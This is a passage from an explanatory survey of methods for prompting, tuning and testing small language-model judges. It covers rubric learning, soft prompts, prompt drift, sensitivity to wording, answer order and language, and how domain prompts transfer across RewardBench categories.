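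Prompts for the same model tend to make many of the same mistakes, so the real inflation is usually smaller. But a search with several rounds repeats this selection. Xu and colleagues' rule accepts any improvement, so a guideline that scores well by chance can enter the prompt and stay there. This is overfitting, where the prompt suits chance features of the development set as well as the task.

A held-out set reveals the problem because its pairs were not used to choose the prompt. In the example, the winning prompt would score about 80% on fresh pairs, and the drop from 86.5% would show how much of its lead was luck. Using the held-out set to choose between two finished prompts makes it part of the search, so an unbiased score then requires new pairs.

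### What about 20 labels can do

A held-out set can also be too small to support a conclusion. Granqvist and colleagues drew examples for the judge's prompt from 20 of their labelled outputs and kept 10 for testing. The judge, a large model called Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored single outputs on a three-step scale. Alignment was 1 for an exact match with the experts' majority vote, 0.5 for a difference of one step, and 0 for a difference of two. Average alignment on the 10 test outputs rose from 0.80 to 0.86.

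Ten outputs with four scores each give 40 comparisons, so the gain amounts to five scores moving one step closer to the experts' scores. A different ten outputs might have shown no gain, or a larger one.

Before the researchers added examples, the judge was stricter than the experts about completeness in all seven cases where they differed. In four of these, it withheld full marks because a table lacked a column on similarity to the input molecule. In two of those four, an expert noted the same omission but still called the output complete. The judge applied the written requirement, whereas the experts seem to have asked whether the output was useful. Someone has to decide which standard is right before more tuning makes sense.

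In *Towards Spec Learning*, Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) also start from about 20 labels, but turn them into written instructions. A language model reads 20 preference pairs and proposes rules that would explain the choices. The software merges similar rules, checks them on other pairs, and ranks them by how often they apply and how often they predict the preferred answer. Another model then turns the top-ranked rules into a specification of 150 to 300 words. The researchers assigned each pair to the training or test set using a code computed from its text, so identical pairs always went into the same set.

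The specifications were designed mainly to guide a 32-billion-parameter model as it writes answers, but one experiment used their rules for judging. A judge counted how many rules each answer satisfied, and the answer with the higher count won.

| Type of comparison | Judge without the rules | Judge with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Secure and vulnerable code | 45.0% | 66.7% |
| Correct and buggy code | 98.0% | 98.7% |
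| Therapy replies | 92.0% | 96.0% |
| Technical questions | 74.0% | 69.0% |
| Factual humility | 77.3% | 72.7% |
| Average | 77.3% | 80.6% |

The average gain of 3.3 points comes entirely from secure code, where the judge scored below chance without the rules. Across the other four datasets, the average fell from 85.3% to 84.1%. Like handwritten rubrics, the rules apparently help mainly when the judge would not otherwise apply the right criteria.

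The method failed on a dataset of general helpfulness, where the requests had little in common. Answers written with the specification beat those written without it only 55% of the time, while DPO training on 1,000 pairs reached 70%. Using up to 50 pairs for the specification did not help. A few rules probably can't describe what people want in answers to every kind of request.

Results could also change sharply from one set of pairs to another. On factual humility, answers written with a specification beat those of the DPO-trained model 93% of the time when the specification came from 20 pairs, but 27% of the time when it came from 30. A language model judged all these comparisons, and no human study checked its verdicts. A developer who compiles a specification from 20 pairs should therefore read it and test it on other pairs, especially since any bias in the original pairs can become a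 rule in the specification.

For small judges, the strongest results come from two related methods that improve rubrics without changing the judge's weights. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) learns rubrics from preference data. These rubrics raised Qwen3-8B's score on RewardBench 2 by 6.5 points to 80.9%, while a conventional reward model trained from the same base scored 78.2%. *Open Rubric System* (2026) refines a general rubric that guides the judge in writing more specific ones. With this method, Qwen3-8B averaged 82.6 on four benchmarks, compared with 77.6 for a reward model trained from the same base on 26 million pairs.

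A prompted small model can evidently match or beat one trained to judge preferences, at least on these tests. The comparison covers accuracy but not the compute needed to run each model. A conventional reward model produces a score in a single pass, whereas a rubric judge must process the rubric and usually generate a written assessment.

### Replacing words with learned vectors

Soft prompt tuning removes the need to find the right words. A language model converts each token of text into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. A soft prompt is a series of extra vectors whose values come from training, so they need not correspond to any words. The model receives

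(p₁, …, p_m, e₁, …, e_n),

where the e vectors come from the text and the p vectors are the soft prompt. Training changes only the p vectors, and it minimises

−log P(y | p₁, …, p_m, x),

where x is the text and y is the human rating. The model's own weights stay fixed. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, used 32 vectors. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers each, that means training about 131,000 numbers and leaving eight billion alone.

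The researchers tested four models, with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, as judges of replies from shopping chatbots. The models rated single replies from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. The researchers measured agreement with human ratings using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for chance, and negative for systematic disagreement. Adding a soft prompt to a short rubric improved agreement in all 12 combinations of model and quality. The best version of Qwen 3.5 9B agreed with people more than either of two hosted GPT models did on all three qualities.

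Some of the gains came from correcting basic errors in interpreting the task. A polite reply scores 5 on the toxicity scale, but Llama 3.1 8B partly reversed the scale. With the short rubric, its agreement with people was −0.54, and reversing its ratings would have raised that to 0.39. The longer guidelines that the human annotators had used raised it to 0.64, and the soft prompt raised it to about 0.75, so clearer writing achieved most of the soft prompt's gain on this task.

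Soft prompts also need far more labels than the methods that start from 20. The training set contained 9,615 replies, and three people rated each one, giving 28,845 ratings for every quality. Training has to be repeated for each model and each quality, and nobody can tell what standard was learned by reading the resulting vectors. When Janusko and colleagues applied the toxicity prompts to a different dataset, agreement improved for every model but reached only 0.41 for Llama 3.1 8B.

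### Keeping a prompt up to date

A judge's ratings may agree less with people's when users start asking different things or the developer's policy changes. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) call this "judge drift" in *PromptOps*, and they treat prompt design as continuing maintenance. Their system compares the judge's ratings with human feedback as it arrives. Its four components determine when to revise the prompt, select the revision method, select the feedback to learn from, and write the new prompt.

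The researchers compared five methods of revision. In the simplest, a stronger model writes 12 new rubrics, six from scratch and six based on the current one, and the method keeps whichever rubric, new or current, scores best on recent feedback. Two others select examples for the prompt, and the last two, GEPA and SIMBA, learn from records of the judge's earlier work. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano and Gemma 4 26B, which is above the small range, and they rated single replies from 1 to 5.

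Each run presented 500 conversation turns and revised the prompt after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. In one experiment, the mix of good and bad replies changed abruptly after turn 214. The figures below are for GPT-5.4-nano with a medium-sized version of the rubric method, on streams where low-rated replies came first. The error is the average distance from the human rating.

| Period | Error | Compared with never revising the prompt |
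|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.37 | 58.0% lower |
| Just after the change | 0.66 | 12.1% higher |
| After the final revision | 0.52 | 24.9% lower |

The revised prompt did worse than the original on the new mix of replies. Kleinkop and colleagues suggest that revision had specialised the prompt to past feedback, though they did not establish the cause. If so, this was overfitting that a held-out set from the same period could not reveal, because its pairs would share the old mix. A developer who expects change could keep some older and unusual cases in the test set.

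By the end, all 12 combinations of judge and method that the researchers tested for drift again did better than the unrevised prompt, though most by less than before the change. No method was best for both judges. In most settings, revising the prompt as soon as recent errors passed a threshold worked better than revising it on a fixed schedule. In the best setting, this lowered the rubric method's overall error from 0.53 to 0.47.

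The system automates the revisions but needs a steady supply of labels. In these experiments, it received a human rating immediately after every turn. Real feedback would be rarer, later and less consistent, and the study doesn't show how much of the benefit would remain.

### Trying to do without human labels

If labels are the main remaining expense, language models could provide the feedback too. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) does this for prompts that tell a model how to solve a task. A language model judge compares the answers produced under two prompts, and the search concentrates on comparisons whose outcome is still uncertain. The search favours the prompt that beats the most other prompts, and creates new candidates by altering the current best one.

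This method beat the other label-free methods on 13 of 16 reasoning tasks. But on a task about geometric shapes, choosing the prompt with labels gave accuracy 11.4 points higher than choosing it with the judge. The judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, was barely better than chance at telling which of two different answers to that task was right. A search like this can only be as good as its judge, so it is a poor way to improve the judge itself. A developer who already had a reliable judge could use it to label the pairs.

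A small judge can't safely write its own rubrics either. In *C2* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter judge averaged about 55% when it reasoned without a rubric and 52.8% with rubrics it had written.

In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested a more modest use of machine feedback. They split existing human-written rubrics into separate clauses. Five judges from three companies applied each clause to a sample of texts, and a language model rewrote the clauses on which the judges disagreed most. They used human labels only in the final evaluation.

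On a set of news summaries, the new wording raised agreement among the judges by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, with a 95% interval from 0.046 to 0.092. Agreement with human experts changed by −0.007 on a measure of how similarly two raters rank texts, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021. On medical conversations and general chat, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the standard the researchers had set in advance.

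They also rewrote an equal number of clauses chosen at random from the rest. This did little to improve agreement among the judges, so targeting the disputed clauses mattered. But on all three datasets, the judges agreed with people slightly more after the random edits than after the targeted ones, though the differences were small enough to be chance.

The likely explanation is that a disputed clause has several reasonable readings, and the judges' disagreement doesn't show which one people meant. Suppose a rubric says that a summary should cover "the important points", and the judges disagree about whether that includes the date of an event. The editing model might then revise the rubric to require dates. All five judges would now agree with each other, but if the experts never cared about dates, the judges would agree less with the experts.

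Han and Kim recommend using disagreement between judges to find unclear clauses, then using a small set of human labels or the original annotation instructions to decide what each clause should mean. Their procedure picked out 23 clauses across the three datasets, few enough for a person to settle one by one.

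## Checking that verdicts survive changes of wording, order, language and judge model

Two prompts that mean the same thing can produce different verdicts. This makes it hard for a developer to tell whether a safety prompt harms a judge on mathematics, because a safety prompt and a mathematics prompt differ in wording as well as meaning.

Suppose a judge gets 160 of 200 mathematics pairs right with a mathematics prompt and 154 with a safety prompt. This three-point drop is weak evidence against the safety prompt if rewording the mathematics prompt, without changing its meaning, also changes 20 verdicts. If each change is equally likely to correct a verdict or spoil one, the rewording alone will move accuracy by at least three points, up or down, about one time in four.

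A developer can measure these effects on labelled pairs before trying a prompt on a new domain.

1. Run the same prompt twice on the same pairs. Any verdicts that differ show the judge's own noise. Hosted models can vary even on settings that should make them repeatable.
2. Write several versions of the prompt that keep its meaning, and run each one. Compare the number of changed verdicts with the number from step 1.
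3. Swap the two answers in every pair and run the prompt again. Compare which answer won, not which letter the judge gave.
4. Run the same prompts on a second judge model. If users write in several languages, run translated pairs too.

Evaluators should record both accuracy and the changed verdicts at every step, because new errors and corrected verdicts can offset each other and leave accuracy unchanged. A difference between two domain prompts is meaningful when it is clearly larger than the differences between versions of one prompt.

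### What rewording costs

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, carried out the first two steps on 25 judges from eight developers. Their 880 items come from collections that people had already labelled. Each item has two instructions for the same decision, worded differently. For chatbot answers, for example, one instruction is to say which response is better and another is to pick the stronger response.

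The Judge Sensitivity Score is the share of items on which a judge gives the same verdict under both instructions. It ignores whether the verdicts are right, so a judge that is always wrong in the same way scores a perfect 1. To remove the judge's own noise, Bellibatlu and colleagues also repeat an instruction unchanged and calculate

ΔJSS = JSS(reworded) − JSS(repeated).

If a judge agrees with itself on 98% of items when the instruction is identical and on 91% when it is reworded, its ΔJSS is −0.07. The table gives the average losses, excluding judges from tasks where their results were too noisy to interpret.

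| Task | Items | Verdict | Loss from rewording | Clearly above 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 250 | Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.181 | Yes |
| Factual accuracy of a statement | 250 | Yes or no | 0.057 | Yes |
| Preference between two chatbot answers | 130 | A or B | 0.045 | No |
| Relevance of two passages to a query | 250 | A or B | 0.034 | No |

The researchers treat a loss below 0.02 as too small to matter in practice, a threshold they set after seeing the first judge's results. All four tasks clear it if each judge counts as independent evidence. But seven of the 25 judges come from one developer, and models with the same training data and methods probably share the same sensitivities. Grouping the judges by developer widens the uncertainty, and then only coherence and factual accuracy clear the threshold. Preference narrowly misses it, though the best estimate is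 still that rewording changes four or five more preference verdicts in every 100 than repetition does.

Most of the large loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged ratings of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074. A slight change in the judge's assessment can turn a 3 into a 4 but often leaves a choice between A and B unchanged. Developers who rate each answer separately can therefore expect ratings to change more often than A/B verdicts would.

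Two of the judges are small models. The table shows how often each gave the same verdict when the researchers repeated or reworded the instruction.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, repeated | Llama 3.1 8B, reworded | Loss | Qwen3-8B, repeated | Qwen3-8B, reworded | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1.000 | 0.668 | 0.332 | 0.728 | 0.560 | 0.168* |
| Factual accuracy | 0.998 | 0.884 | 0.114 | 0.912 | 0.852 | 0.060 |
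| Preference | 0.981 | 0.911 | 0.058 | 0.827 | 0.769 | 0.065* |
| Relevance | 0.992 | 0.896 | 0.072 | 0.908 | 0.870 | 0.032 |

(For preference and relevance, the loss uses only one order of the answers, so it doesn't exactly equal the difference between the columns.)

Qwen3-8B isn't the steadier judge, although it seems to lose less agreement on most tasks when the prompt is reworded. It changes 17% of its preference verdicts even when the prompt is unchanged, so there is less agreement for rewording to reduce. For this reason, the researchers don't interpret a loss when agreement on the repeated instruction is below 0.90, as in the two entries marked with an asterisk. About 11% of Qwen3-8B's preference replies were also unreadable, which count as disagreement, so a stricter output format might fix much of the problem.

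The same effect can make a judge look more stable when it has become less stable. When the researchers ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent harness, the software that lets a model work as an agent, its loss on preference fell from 0.081 to 0.012, but its agreement on repeated prompts also fell, from 0.965 to 0.881. A developer should measure stability in the system where the judge will run.

Choosing a larger model may not help. Across Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, results did not improve steadily with size on any task.

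These instructions are two or three short sentences with no rubric. Rewording a page of safety guidelines could change more verdicts, because there is more to reword, or fewer, because detailed criteria leave less to interpretation. Bellibatlu and colleagues also had no independent person or model confirm that their paired instructions mean the same thing. Their averages are a reason to run the test on one's own prompt, but a poor guide to its result.

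### Which answer comes first

Answer order usually affects small judges more than rewording does. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* tested this with Qwen3-4B on a sample of RewardBench pairs. The figures are the share of pairs on which the model chose the same answer in both orders.

| Mode | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 95.3% | 72.8% | 88.9% | 76.4% | 83.4% |
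| With reasoning | 95.3% | 80.0% | 93.4% | 96.4% | 91.3% |

Reasoning raises accuracy and removes most of the inconsistency on mathematics and code. It helps less on Chat Hard, where one verdict in five still changes when the order is swapped. The study sampled verdicts with some randomness, so part of the inconsistency is probably noise that would also appear without a swap.

In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) ruled out noise between runs by making four small judges deterministic. They ran 100 pairs twice in the original order, and no verdict changed. Swapping the answers in the same pairs changed between 19 and 47 verdicts. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed after swapping on two larger sets. JudgeBench has difficult pairs on subjects such as mathematics and coding, and MT-Bench has chatbot conversations.

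| Judge | JudgeBench (534 pairs) | MT-Bench (1,802 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.4% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.5% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.3% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.3% | 19.2% |

On JudgeBench, Qwen3-1.7B is no more consistent than a judge that picks A or B by tossing a coin, which would change its choice half the time. Consistency also does not guarantee accuracy, since judges were right on only 60% to 69% of the JudgeBench pairs where they chose the same answer both times.

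Testing a judge with the answers in only one order can make its accuracy meaningless. An earlier version of JudgeSense always put the correct answer first, so a judge that replied "A" to everything would have had a perfect score. Training a model as a judge doesn't necessarily remove its bias toward one position. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that the accuracy of RRM-7B, a trained 7-billion-parameter judge, differed by 46.2 points on one instruction-following test depending on the order. The paper's own judge, which saw answers in random order during training, was much more stable.

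Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the probabilities corrects a constant bias. To see why, add a term to the Bradley–Terry model. Let d be how much better the judge rates answer 1 than answer 2, and let b be its lean towards whichever answer comes first. The probability that it prefers answer 1 is

σ(d + b) when answer 1 comes first, and σ(d − b) when it comes second.

The average of the two is above one half exactly when d is positive, whatever the value of b.

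Averaging a judge's results over both answer orders can compensate for a strong order bias. Liu, Fan and Fu (2026), in *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, compared three judges on pairs of answers in 47 language varieties. Qwen3.8-27B, which is larger than the small models covered here, chose the same answer in both orders only 76.6% of the time, against 93.2% for Jev, a model built to output probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts. After averaging, Qwen and Jev were almost equally accurate, at 74.7% and 74.6%. GPT-6.1 was the most consistent, at 94.6%, but its accuracy was 72.0%. The researchers had only its text verdicts, so when the two orders gave conflicting verdicts, they counted a tie worth half a point.

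Judging every pair twice doubles the number of model calls. If b were constant, a developer could estimate it from a sample, subtract it and judge the remaining pairs once. *DIAL* (2026) takes a statistical approach of this kind and separates the effect of order from how well the judges match human preferences. Each judge needs its own estimate. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order in 908 comparisons of summaries, and in 87% of those it chose whichever summary came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict depended on the order in only 142, and it leaned much less towards either position. A constant b also can't describe a judge that favours the first position on some pairs and the second on others.

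Shaik and colleagues suggest another way to save computation. They trained a probe on the model's activations just before the first verdict to predict whether swapping the answers would change it. For Qwen3-8B, the probe scored a pair whose verdict would flip above one whose verdict wouldn't 85% of the time, compared with only 62% for Llama 3.1 8B. A developer could run the second order only on pairs with high scores, but Shaik and colleagues did not test how much computation this would save or how many flips it would miss.

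Rating answers one at a time avoids bias from the order of the answers, but *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that order within the rubric also affects ratings. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge in the study, balancing that order changed the top-ranked answer for 21% to 38% of requests. Randomly shuffling the order was enough when the goal was only to improve correlation with human ratings.

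### The same pair in another language

Translating a comparison changes its wording but not which answer is better. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) translated 419 pairs of answers into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English. In each pair, one answer objectively follows the instruction better. Four commercial judges changed between 10.7% and 14.4% of their verdicts. All were most accurate in English, and GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 78.8% in English to 72.8% in Chinese.

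When Yin showed the judges an English answer and its Chinese translation, they usually called a tie, and when they didn't, they chose the Chinese version more often. The lower accuracy must therefore have a cause other than a preference for English, such as weaker comprehension or small errors in the translations. Swapping the order of the answers in English changed 13.6% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts, about as many as translating them into Chinese (14.2%). Yin did not run the same prompt twice, so some of both figures may be noise.

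The loss can be much larger in languages with less training data. Liu and colleagues asked judges whether answers to multiple-choice questions were correct, in English and 22 other languages. Jev's verdicts matched its English ones 93.4% of the time overall but 77.5% in Yoruba. Most of its new errors in languages with less training data were wrong answers it accepted, whereas Qwen3.8-27B more often rejected right ones. A safety judge with Jev's tendency might let harmful answers through in these languages, which its developers are least able to check.

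Qwen3-4B, a small judge, averaged 75.6% without reasoning and 84.5% with it on a sample from a multilingual version of RewardBench. Both were a few points below its English scores.

Translating the instructions as well made almost no difference for Jev, which scored 89.4% with English instructions and 89.2% with translated ones, so Liu and colleagues recommend English by default. Translation changes other judges' scores much more, raising some and lowering others.

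### One prompting method on four judges

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) compared nine prompting strategies across four judge models and 27 languages. The strategies included adding examples, asking for reasoning, giving the judge a role, and writing the instructions in the language of the answer. The judges were Aya Expanse 32B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen2.5 72B. They rated one answer at a time from 1 to 5, producing more than a million ratings.

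The researchers then calculated η² for each factor, which is the share of the variation in the ratings that the factor accounts for. An η² of 0.10 means 10% of the variation.

| Task | Judge | Strategy | Interaction of judge and strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 0.087 | 0.012 | 0.056 |
| Translation | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Summaries | 0.438 | 0.057 | 0.165 |
| Question answering | 0.251 | 0.059 | 0.247 |
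| Mathematics | 0.222 | 0.036 | 0.297 |

The interaction between strategy and judge measures how much a strategy's effect depends on which judge uses it. This interaction is almost five times as large as the average effect of strategy, so a strategy that raises one judge's ratings may leave another's unchanged or lower them.

Translated instructions raised Gemma's ratings by 0.83 points on average and lowered Aya's by 0.32, with a drop of 2.16 in Yoruba. Some of Gemma's rise occurred because it rated answers far more harshly than the other judges did with the plain English prompt, but in line with them under every other strategy. On translations into African languages, translated instructions also raised Gemma's correlation with human ratings from 0.406 with an English prompt to 0.455, but lowered Aya's from 0.326 to 0.219. Native speakers had checked only some of the translated prompts,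 so bad translations may explain part of Aya's decline.

Variation in ratings is an imperfect guide for preference judging, because a judge that takes one point off every answer adds a lot of variation without changing which of two answers wins. Most of the answers were also human-written references, so ratings could differ only a little on some tasks. The correlations with human judgments are better evidence that the strategy has to suit the judge. None of the four judges is small, so the size of the effect on an 8-billion-parameter model is unknown.

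### Criteria that kept their advantage on five judges

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, got a very different result. They showed GPT-OSS-120B pairs from a public preference dataset and asked it for criteria that would tell the better answer from the worse. This produced a bank of about 1,000 criteria. They then trained a small network to pick the relevant ones for each request and learned a weight for each. To compare two answers, a judge assesses them on six criteria, and the software calculates

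F = Σ αᵢ(x) · wᵢ · zᵢ,

where zᵢ is positive if answer 1 does better on criterion i and negative if answer 2 does, αᵢ(x) is the criterion's relevance to the request x, and wᵢ is its general importance. Answer 1 wins if F is positive.

The researchers kept the criteria and weights fixed while changing the judge. The table shows accuracy on RubricBench, a set of 1,147 difficult pairs whose superficial features often mislead judges.

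| Judge | Learned criteria | Direct comparison | Rubric written by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82.8% | 55.2% | 59.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 77.4% | 55.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.3% | 56.1% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.2% | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 82.4% | 63.7% | 57.6% |
| Average | 80.6% | 57.4% | 57.3% |

These results differ from the strategy study's partly because of what the prompts contain. Asking a judge to reason or play a role adds no information about which answer people prefer, and its effect depends on how the model was trained to respond. The learned criteria contain information from more than 30,000 labelled comparisons, which any judge able to apply the criteria can use.

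The weighting done outside the judge may matter even more. When Sun and colleagues kept the same six criteria but gave them equal weight, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell to 64.3%. About two thirds of its gain over direct comparison therefore depends on the weights, which stay the same whichever judge answers the questions. A developer who copied the criteria into an ordinary prompt and asked for an overall verdict would leave out those weights.

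The tests also measured different things. Harshness inflates the differences between judges in the strategy study, but accuracy on pairs ignores how harsh a judge is overall. RubricBench leaves much room for improvement, because direct comparison does little better than guessing. On easier tests, the learned criteria barely helped GPT-OSS-120B, and on RewardBench Safety they lowered its score from 91.4% to 82.8%. Running the nine strategies and the learned criteria on the same pairs with the same judges would show how much each of these explanations contributes.

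Small judges may also struggle to apply the criteria. On the easier half of the test in *RubricEval* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B scored only about 65% at deciding whether an answer met a single criterion. Guessing would score 50%, and much larger judges scored around 90%.

*EvoLM* (2026) tested this kind of transfer on small judges. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write rubrics that helped Qwen3-1.7B tell better answers from worse ones, then gave the rubrics to other judges. The scores are averages on RewardBench 2, and the baseline uses rubrics that the 8-billion-parameter model wrote before this training.

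| Judge | Rubrics before training | Rubrics after training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (used in training) | 26.2 | 46.0 | +19.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.7 | 62.4 | +22.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 40.5 | 43.9 | +3.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 30.1 | 28.7 | −1.4 |

On this test, the rubrics transferred well to a larger model from the same family but barely at all to the other two, although Mistral 7B gained 11 points on JudgeBench. Training had replaced vague labels with specific checks. One rubric for a geometry problem put 80% of its weight on whether the answer gave a maximum area of 144. A judge can apply such a check easily, but the check is reliable only if the rubric writer solved the problem correctly. Specific checks also did not make the rubrics work equally well on every small model, so a developer who replaces a Qwen judge with a Mistral one should expect to choose and test the prompt again.

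## Testing one prompt across many tasks

A judge given a safety prompt will eventually have to compare answers to requests that have nothing to do with safety. For example, a user who asks a chatbot about picking locks may next ask for a sorting function. To measure how the safety prompt affects judgments on coding requests, a developer can run every prompt on every domain while keeping the judge and the labelled pairs fixed.

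### The prompt-by-domain table

The results fit in a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each domain. Write A(p, d) for the judge's accuracy on domain d with prompt p, and p_d for the prompt written for domain d. The transfer gap is

G(p, d) = A(p_d, d) − A(p, d).

The gap is the accuracy a judge loses when it is given prompt p instead of the domain's own prompt. If a judge scores 80% on mathematics with a mathematics prompt and 77% with a safety prompt, the gap is 3 points.

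The gap doesn't show whether the mismatched prompt does any harm. The same judge might score only 70% on mathematics with no prompt, in which case the safety prompt would raise its score by 7 points. The table therefore needs a row for no prompt. It also needs a row for a generic prompt, such as "You are a helpful AI assistant.", because a judge may do better with any prompt than with none. If the generic prompt produces the same gain as a domain prompt, the gain can't come from the domain-specific content.

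Xu and colleagues published enough scores to fill in such a table for their density-ratio judge. Each of their three domain prompts combines guidelines with a worked example. The scores date from 2024, so the differences between rows are more useful than the scores. The figures are percentage accuracy on RewardBench, and an asterisk marks a prompt tested on its own domain.

| Prompt | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
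|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2 | 60.5 | 82.4 | 73.8 |
| Generic | 91.1 | 60.8 | 83.5 | 87.8 |
| Safety | 88.3 | 61.8 | 91.0* | 87.7 |
| Code and mathematics | 91.6 | 60.1 | 89.9 | 89.7* |
| Chat-hard | 89.1 | 69.7* | 89.1 | 85.9 |

Each gap is the matched score minus the other score, in percentage points. Chat has no gap because it has no prompt of its own.

| Prompt used instead of the matched one | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
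|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 8.6 | 15.9 |
| Generic | 8.9 | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| Safety | 7.9 | – | 2.0 |
| Code and mathematics | 9.6 | 1.1 | – |
| Chat-hard | – | 1.9 | 3.8 |

The matched prompt is far ahead of every alternative only in the Chat Hard category. On Safety, it leads the other two domain prompts by less than 2 points.

Category scores are a better guide here than overall scores, because some overall scores don't match the average of their categories. For example, the study reports 80.1 overall for the generic prompt, but its four category scores average 80.8. An average can also hide a gain in one category that offsets a loss in another. With the four safety guidelines and no example, the average is 79.9, close to the generic prompt's, but the score is 8.1 points higher on Safety and 10.2 points lower on Reasoning.

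### Why a safety prompt seems to help with mathematics

Mismatched prompts mostly do better than no prompt. Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning were each tested with two mismatched domain prompts, and five of the six scores are higher than the same category's score without a prompt. The safety prompt raises Reasoning from 73.8 to 87.7, even though its guidelines contain nothing about mathematics or code.

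The generic prompt, a single sentence without any domain content, scores 87.8 on Reasoning by itself. The gain of almost 14 points therefore does not come from the safety content, and it is not evidence that safety guidelines make a judge more careful in general. The chat-hard prompt scores slightly lower than the generic one, at 85.9, and the code and mathematics prompt scores only 1.9 points higher.

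Xu and colleagues call the generic prompt's effect unexpected and don't explain it. The prompt must affect the strong and the weak model unequally on mathematics and code, or the ratio wouldn't change. One possible reason is that the researchers' template has a slot for a system message (text that sets up the assistant before the user speaks), and the strong model may have been trained more often with that slot filled. A developer could test this by trying several bland system messages. If all of them raised the Reasoning score about equally, the presence of a message would matter more than its wording.

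Safety follows a different pattern. The generic prompt raises the safety score by only 1.1 points, to 83.5, but the code and mathematics prompt raises it to 89.9 and the chat-hard prompt to 89.1. Those two prompts, though meant for other subjects, produce most of the gain that the safety prompt does.

The three domain prompts share a layout that the generic prompt lacks, which includes an instruction to give "a relevant, correct, and logical answer", a worked example, and the label "Good Assistant:". Any of these could make careful replies, including refusals, more probable. The one-sentence generic prompt is therefore too weak a baseline for prompts with examples. A better baseline would keep the whole layout and use an example from a neutral subject, such as two replies to a request for a train timetable.

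The chat score is 0.6 to 3.9 points lower with each domain prompt than with no prompt. The generic prompt also lowers it, by 1.1 points, and the code and mathematics prompt lowers it slightly less than that. The clearest loss is with the safety prompt, which scores 2.8 points below the generic prompt, a difference of about 10 of the 358 pairs.

### What safety guidelines cost without an example

When Xu and colleagues added their safety guidelines one at a time, accuracy on Safety rose with each of the first four, but accuracy fell in other categories.

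| Prompt | Chat | Chat Hard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 91.1 | 60.8 | 87.8 |
| Add: answer clear, constructive questions | 93.8 | 56.8 | 81.2 |
| Add: recognise jokes, puns and fiction | 94.7 | 57.7 | 82.6 |
| Add: refuse harmful requests | 93.0 | 60.1 | 82.4 |
| Add: handle sensitive topics with empathy | 91.1 | 59.2 | 77.6 |
| Add: ask for clarification of ambiguous questions | 89.4 | 55.9 | 74.9 |
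| First four guidelines and an example | 88.3 | 61.8 | 87.7 |

The judge's reasoning score is 10.2 points lower with the four-guideline prompt than with the generic prompt. Adding the fifth guideline brings it almost back to 73.8, its score without any prompt.

The refusal guideline lowers Reasoning by only 0.2 points, although a developer might expect it to interfere with ordinary requests. Most of the loss comes with the first guideline, which asks for practical and positive guidance, and the fourth, which asks for empathy. Both encourage a supportive, conversational manner, which a correct function or proof often lacks. Either this mismatch or the extra length could explain the losses.

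The prompt with four guidelines scores highest on Safety, but the one with two may be the better choice across tasks. The two-guideline prompt scores 89.3 on Safety, which is 2.3 points lower, but it scores 5.0 points higher on Reasoning and 3.6 points higher on Chat.

Adding a worked safety example to the four guidelines raised the Reasoning score from 77.6 to 87.7, the same as with the generic prompt. Adding an example to the guidelines written by a language model also raised Reasoning, from 80.0 to 86.9, and Chat Hard from 53.7 to 60.3. Chat fell slightly in both cases.

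It is surprising that an example conversation about hacking would improve a judge's performance on mathematics. The improvement may come from the instruction to be correct and logical, which is included with the example. Xu and colleagues didn't test that instruction separately. Until someone does, a developer with a similar judge could copy the whole layout, but shouldn't assume that any example would have the same effect without the instruction.

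### Changing the example's domain

Swapping the example in a prompt and seeing which scores change tests domain content more directly. Xu and colleagues scored 17 prompts, each containing one example. Six examples came from their Chat Hard pool, three from their Safety pool and eight from their pool for mathematics, code and reasoning. This table averages their scores by pool.

| Domain of the example | Examples | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
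|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat Hard | 6 | 91.3 | 65.3 | 89.7 | 87.8 |
| Safety | 3 | 90.1 | 62.1 | 90.6 | 87.3 |
| Reasoning | 8 | 91.2 | 61.1 | 89.4 | 87.7 |

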